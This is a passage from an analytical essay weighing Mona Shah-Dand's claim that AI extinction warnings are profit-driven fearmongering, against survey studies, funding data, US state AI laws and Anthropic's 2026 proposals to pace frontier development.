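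On 2 December 2026, the European Union also began to apply a ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban can stop some fake nudes from being made, whereas a removal rule helps only after someone has published them. It will be harder to enforce against developers outside Europe and people who run the software on their own computers.

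The wider change in European law was less favourable to Shah-Dand's cause. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment that introduced the ban also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Those systems include software that screens job applicants, where the discrimination she writes about can deprive someone of a livelihood. Lawmakers acted quickly against an abuse that almost nobody defends, but they gave companies more time to address discrimination that is built into ordinary business.

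### Working with the companies she criticises

Shah-Dand earns money through Lighthouse3 from the kind of promise she distrusts, which leaves her open to an obvious objection. Women in AI Ethics (WAIE) also works directly with technology companies. WAIE's *Multi-Stakeholder Approach to Reskilling & Emerging AI Roles* describes a breakfast the organisation held with Microsoft in 2023, before the United Nations General Assembly, on retraining women for new jobs in AI. The guest of honour was Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the first woman to lead the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for digital technology. Sarah Bird of Microsoft gave opening remarks alongside Shah-Dand at WAIE's *Annual Summit* (2023).

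Shah-Dand does not seem to have published a defence of these partnerships, but her stated aims suggest one, since she wants companies to hire women and build guardrails, and only companies can do that. WAIE presented the breakfast as a first step towards women's full participation in the AI economy. Shah-Dand also argues that investing in women will "spur innovation", a reason executives can accept without giving up profit.

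Shah-Dand has described this danger herself, observing in a piece about Hinton's career at Google that good standing with the technology giants is lucrative and that the temptation can be hard to resist. A consultant faces the same temptation. She has partly answered the charge by criticising Google by name, and after the Clarke event she insisted that WAIE was neither a billionaire's "pet project" nor a lobby group. But Microsoft has been both a sponsor and a partner, and retraining is a comfortable subject for a company that sells AI because it places the burden of adapting on workers.

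The best evidence of her independence would be a product that a client changed or abandoned on her advice. Consultants can rarely give such an example, because clients usually expect confidentiality.

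## Does talk of extinction serve the people who build AI?

Shah-Dand's main text on extinction is "Changing the things we cannot accept", a short essay that Women in AI Ethics published on 5 May 2023. Geoffrey Hinton had just left Google, saying he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without worrying about the company's business. Shah-Dand thought he was joining others who profit from spreading fear about AI.

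The essay appeared between two documents that brought the subject to a wide audience. In March the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories for a six-month pause. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Shah-Dand does not seem to have commented publicly on either. On 5 June she was a guest on *Women in artificial intelligence* (2023), an episode of the BBC programme The Conversation about whether to accept AI or push back, but the episode's description does not mention extinction.

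Her essay never mentions longtermism, and she seems to have published nothing about existential risk since 2024. Gebru and other critics have said much more on both subjects, but their views are not evidence of hers.

### Her argument, step by step

The essay is angry and moves quickly. Set out in order, its argument is roughly this:

1. The people who warn that AI could destroy humanity make money from AI.
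2. Their warnings bring free publicity, and fear brings sales. Shah-Dand calls this "panic-as-a-business".
3. Words such as "sentience" and "singularity" shift responsibility from the makers to their machines.
4. The press listens to rich and powerful men, although women gave warnings earlier.
5. Money and attention should therefore go to the people, many of them women, who work on the harm AI already does.

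She adds that the warnings are a deliberate distraction, and credits this idea to the writer Maria Farrell. The passage she quotes from Farrell makes a more careful claim, which could hold even if the warnings are sincere. Farrell objects to letting people who helped cause the problem control the story, because that narrows everyone's idea of what to do next.

Shah-Dand calls the concerns of people who warn of extinction "feigned" and the risks "imagined". These are separate accusations, because a person can pretend to worry about a real danger. Her essay gives some reasons to doubt that these people are sincere, but no reason to think that AI could not cause a catastrophe.

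### What a motive can prove

Hinton is an awkward example of somebody selling fear. He had made money from AI. The essay quotes Safiya Noble's remark that other people gave warnings and "didn't collect $44M along the way", the price Google paid for the company Hinton had started with two students. But he was 75 and had quit his job, so it is hard to see what he stood to gain from frightening people into buying Google's products.

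Many others who gave the same warning had no AI to sell. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that academics, politicians and people from civil society signed the May 2023 statement alongside the executives. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that the researcher Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in September 2026 because he thought AI could cause human extinction.

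People who play down extinction can have commercial motives too. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, which Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas co-wrote with Richards and others, argues against worrying about extinction and warns that the prospect may keep people from dealing with the dangers AI poses today. Nick Clegg said something similar when he was Meta's president of global affairs. Shah-Dand's own position is close to this, and it would be silly to reject it because of who else holds it.

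Shah-Dand also has a financial interest, since she ends the essay by asking for money for work like hers. If such an interest were enough to discredit a warning, it would discredit her warning about the industry too. A motive is a good reason to check a claim, especially when the claim depends on information that only the company has. But checking means looking at the evidence about AI, which she doesn't do in the essay.

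### Does fear sell AI?

"Whether it's guns or AI, fear drives more sales," Shah-Dand writes. The comparison is only partly right. People who fear armed strangers may buy a gun to protect themselves, but fear of AI gives a household no such reason to pay for a chatbot. Governments and large companies, however, may buy AI because they fear a rival will have it first. Investors may also take "this could end the world" as a claim about how powerful the product is.

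Frightening stories seem to make AI less attractive to the general public. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 people articles about catastrophic dangers from AI. Afterwards, these readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less faith in safety testing.

Talk of extinction isn't a good way to get people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people, in which existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group. Jobs and children were the strongest. This counts against the idea that executives chose to talk about extinction because it grips the public, although a company that wants to avoid protests might be happy for people to focus on a danger that doesn't move them to act.

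The evidence about investors is more favourable to Shah-Dand. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation, since it could have caused both the investment and the alarm. They are probably right, but the alarm did not deter investors. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, after years of warning about its own technology. Later that month, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on slowing AI down, and its shares rose by about 8% in early trading, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The rise suggests that investors didn't expect the slowdown to cost them much, though one morning's trading cannot show that the warning raised the price.

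### Blaming the machine

Shah-Dand's point about "sentience" is her most testable, and Hou and colleagues came close to testing it. They recruited Americans online and kept the 815 who passed a reading check. Of these, 97 read about catastrophes, and the rest got packets of seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. Half of the packets used human-like wording, such as "how they think", and the other half described the same systems in neutral terms. Before and after reading, people ranked the user, the developer and the AI by how responsible each was for a harm, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours.

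The wording made little or no difference to whom participants blamed. The articles about catastrophe also did not seem to reduce blame on developers. The results were about three times as likely if those articles had no effect on that blame as if they had one. This is moderate evidence against Shah-Dand's claim, but she wrote that the shift happens "subtly", and a single short session cannot rule out a slow change over years of headlines. "How they think" is also a milder phrase than "sentience".

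She also mentions "liability", but there the law has moved in the opposite direction. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires them to report critical incidents within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

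Both laws came largely out of worries about catastrophe, and both put duties on companies, so talk of extreme risks can increase AI makers' responsibility. But the duties are light. A $1 million fine is less than a millionth of what Anthropic was worth when it went public, and neither law does much for someone rejected by a biased hiring system.

### Distraction, and what surveys can't measure

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the best available test of whether extinction stories make people care less about present harms. The three online experiments, run in 2024, involved 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.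 The items came from real news stories, and ChatGPT had rewritten them all in the style of the New York Times so that only the content differed.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter. In the first and third experiments, the extinction headlines raised belief in AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about present harms stayed high, and participants consistently thought those harms were more likely than extinction.

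One result was consistent with Shah-Dand's argument. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment, there was a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be due to chance. The earlier drop was therefore probably due to chance too.

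The experiments are strong evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people forget about discrimination or deepfakes. They are much weaker evidence about institutions. A survey participant can easily worry about two things at once, but a foundation can spend each dollar only once and a legislature has limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, likewise treats the effects on funding and regulation as an open question.

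Swoboda and colleagues tried to answer the question about policy by breaking the distraction argument into claims about investment, executives' influence, companies' messages and legislation. They found little support for any of them. Their best example is from California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and similar harms in 2024 but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter. That is a reason to check the example, which is accurate. But it comes from one state in one year, and a veto is little evidence of how officials had divided their time beforehand.

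The political access is easier to document. According to *Big bang, low bar*, the question of extinction had reached the White House and 10 Downing Street by late 2023. Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to effective altruism, paid for a fellowship that placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich then became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. But to show that talk of extinction distracted them, critics would need to identify action on present harms that the senators would otherwise have taken.

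### AlgorithmWatch and the quarrel with longtermism

That example comes from AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation that investigates automated systems. Its position is between Shah-Dand's and that of the people she attacks. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (September 2025), Müller and Spielkamp took long-term risks seriously but objected to centring policy on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Many of their objections concern longtermism.

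Müller and Spielkamp mainly object to its arithmetic. Suppose the future could hold ten thousand trillion people. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would then save ten billion lives on average, more than everyone alive today. By this calculation, no hospital or anti-discrimination law could do as much good, even though the probability is a guess. They also object that the calculation cannot account for rights, which other people's benefits are not supposed to outweigh.

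The criticism is good, but it doesn't apply to people who fear extinction for the sake of those alive today. With eight billion people, even a 1% chance of extinction in the coming decades would mean 80 million deaths on average, though the 1% is also a guess.

Longtermism was widely criticized by the summer of 2023. The Star's *The fight over a ‘dangerous’ ideology shaping AI debate* (2023) quoted the philosopher Émile Torres, who thinks longtermism is dangerous because it can let the ends justify the means. The article's most striking example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades. When a Twitter user asked him how many people could die to prevent it, he replied that only enough people "to form a viable reproductive population" needed to be left. He later deleted the post.

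Müller and Spielkamp also explain why talk of extinction might suit companies, without accusing anyone of lying. A company keeps its profits unless AI escapes control, in which case nobody will be left to worry about them. It can therefore pay for research on extinction at little risk to its business, whereas a ruling that its product discriminates could cost it money next year. This is a better argument than "panic-as-a-business", but it doesn't apply when people who fear extinction ask for a pause or a ban, because either would hurt sales immediately.

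### Famous men and earlier warnings

Shah-Dand has a stronger case about who gets heard. In *Google's ex-AI chief praised for speaking out*, Thalen contrasted the praise for Hinton with the harassment that women at Google had faced for speaking up years earlier. Google had fired Gebru and Mitchell, while Hinton left on good terms and said he wanted to keep saying good things about the company.

However, Gebru and her co-authors had warned about bias, environmental harm and misleading text, while Hinton feared that machines would become cleverer than people. Reporters may have preferred the man, the celebrity or the more dramatic story. Coxon was far less famous than Hinton, yet his resignation also set off a surge of public attention, which suggests that a frightened insider can make news without being a celebrity. These cases don't show whether a woman would have had the same reception.

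Funding is also uneven. According to Müller and Spielkamp, Open Philanthropy has spent $336 million on research into keeping AI under human control. Shah-Dand wrote in Women in AI Ethics that she had "mostly self-funded" her initiative, and that an adviser who noticed how exhausted she sounded had suggested handing it to a better-funded organisation. She refused because white men led most of the candidate organisations.

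The money spent on extinction research would not necessarily have gone to AI ethics otherwise. Open Philanthropy also funded global health and animal welfare, which may have been more likely to receive it. But Shah-Dand's request for funding doesn't depend on where that money would have gone. People who deal with deepfake abuse or biased software deserve support if they do it well, whether or not AI might also cause human extinction.

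### Has anyone stopped investing?

The essay makes one clear prediction about the billionaires who said they feared their own products. Shah-Dand wrote that "none of them intend to stop investing in this lucrative business". Three and a half years later she has been right, although this was fairly easy to predict.

Anthropic comes closest to being an exception. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed binding rules for the most advanced AI, including risk assessments, outside testing and a limit on how fast companies can use AI to improve AI. He also described a halt to development as "both infeasible and undesirable". Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the company's security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably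 the model does what people intend. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

Forecasters who worry about extinction were less impressed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wrote for the AI Futures Project that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days because other research would continue, though Lifland thought this a slight underestimate. Anthropic had also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland's group expected this wait, if Anthropic kept it up, to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an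 hour to 85.

None of this shows that Amodei's fear is fake. Someone who believes AI is dangerous may still build it because rivals will do so anyway. Shah-Dand quotes Hinton's version of this excuse, "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have", and calls it a convenient rationalisation. The excuse is convenient, but we can test whether an executive means it. One who feels trapped in a race should welcome a law that slows everybody down, while one who only wants publicity should prefer warnings without laws. Amodei has asked for such a law, and in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help develop ways of slowing the race.

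### Unlikely allies

A more cynical explanation is that Anthropic wants rules its competitors will struggle to meet. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". He had made similar charges in September, when he suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation (Hallas, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, 2026). He also asked why companies needed the government's permission to slow down. Bolt's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) treats that question as decisive. The usual answer is that a company that slows down alone loses ground to the others.

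The charge of regulatory capture is plausible for some rules. A rich company that already employs evaluators can pass an audit more cheaply than a new competitor. The charge is less plausible for a waiting period, which would mostly slow down whoever has the strongest model, or for New York's rules, which exempt small firms through a revenue threshold.

Sacks and Shah-Dand make much the same accusation, that AI companies feign fear for profit. But Sacks uses it to resist regulation, and Shah-Dand wants more of it. Persuading the public that the warnings are a sales trick may therefore also help the companies that would rather have no rules.

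People who fear extinction from AI have made Shah-Dand's complaint too. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic went public, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the 2023 statement on extinction, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding" to court investors while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it, which amounts to a charge of ethics-washing. Nate Soares, who runs an institute devoted to the dangers of superintelligence, signed it, as did Torres and the responsible-AI specialist Rumman Chowdhury. Shah-Dand is not among the signatories shown on its website.

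The signers don't agree on much else. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, noted that they include Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who campaigns for faster AI development. Even so, the statement makes it hard to argue that fear of extinction is just industry advertising.

Karpf (2026) argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that even if Amodei's concern is genuine, his company is winning the race and should not be the one to set its pace. This argument keeps the best part of Shah-Dand's suspicion without requiring a judgment about anyone's motives. It also applies to deciding which harms the law should cover. Amodei's five principles deal with testing, oversight and speed, and none of them names discrimination, surveillance or image abuse.
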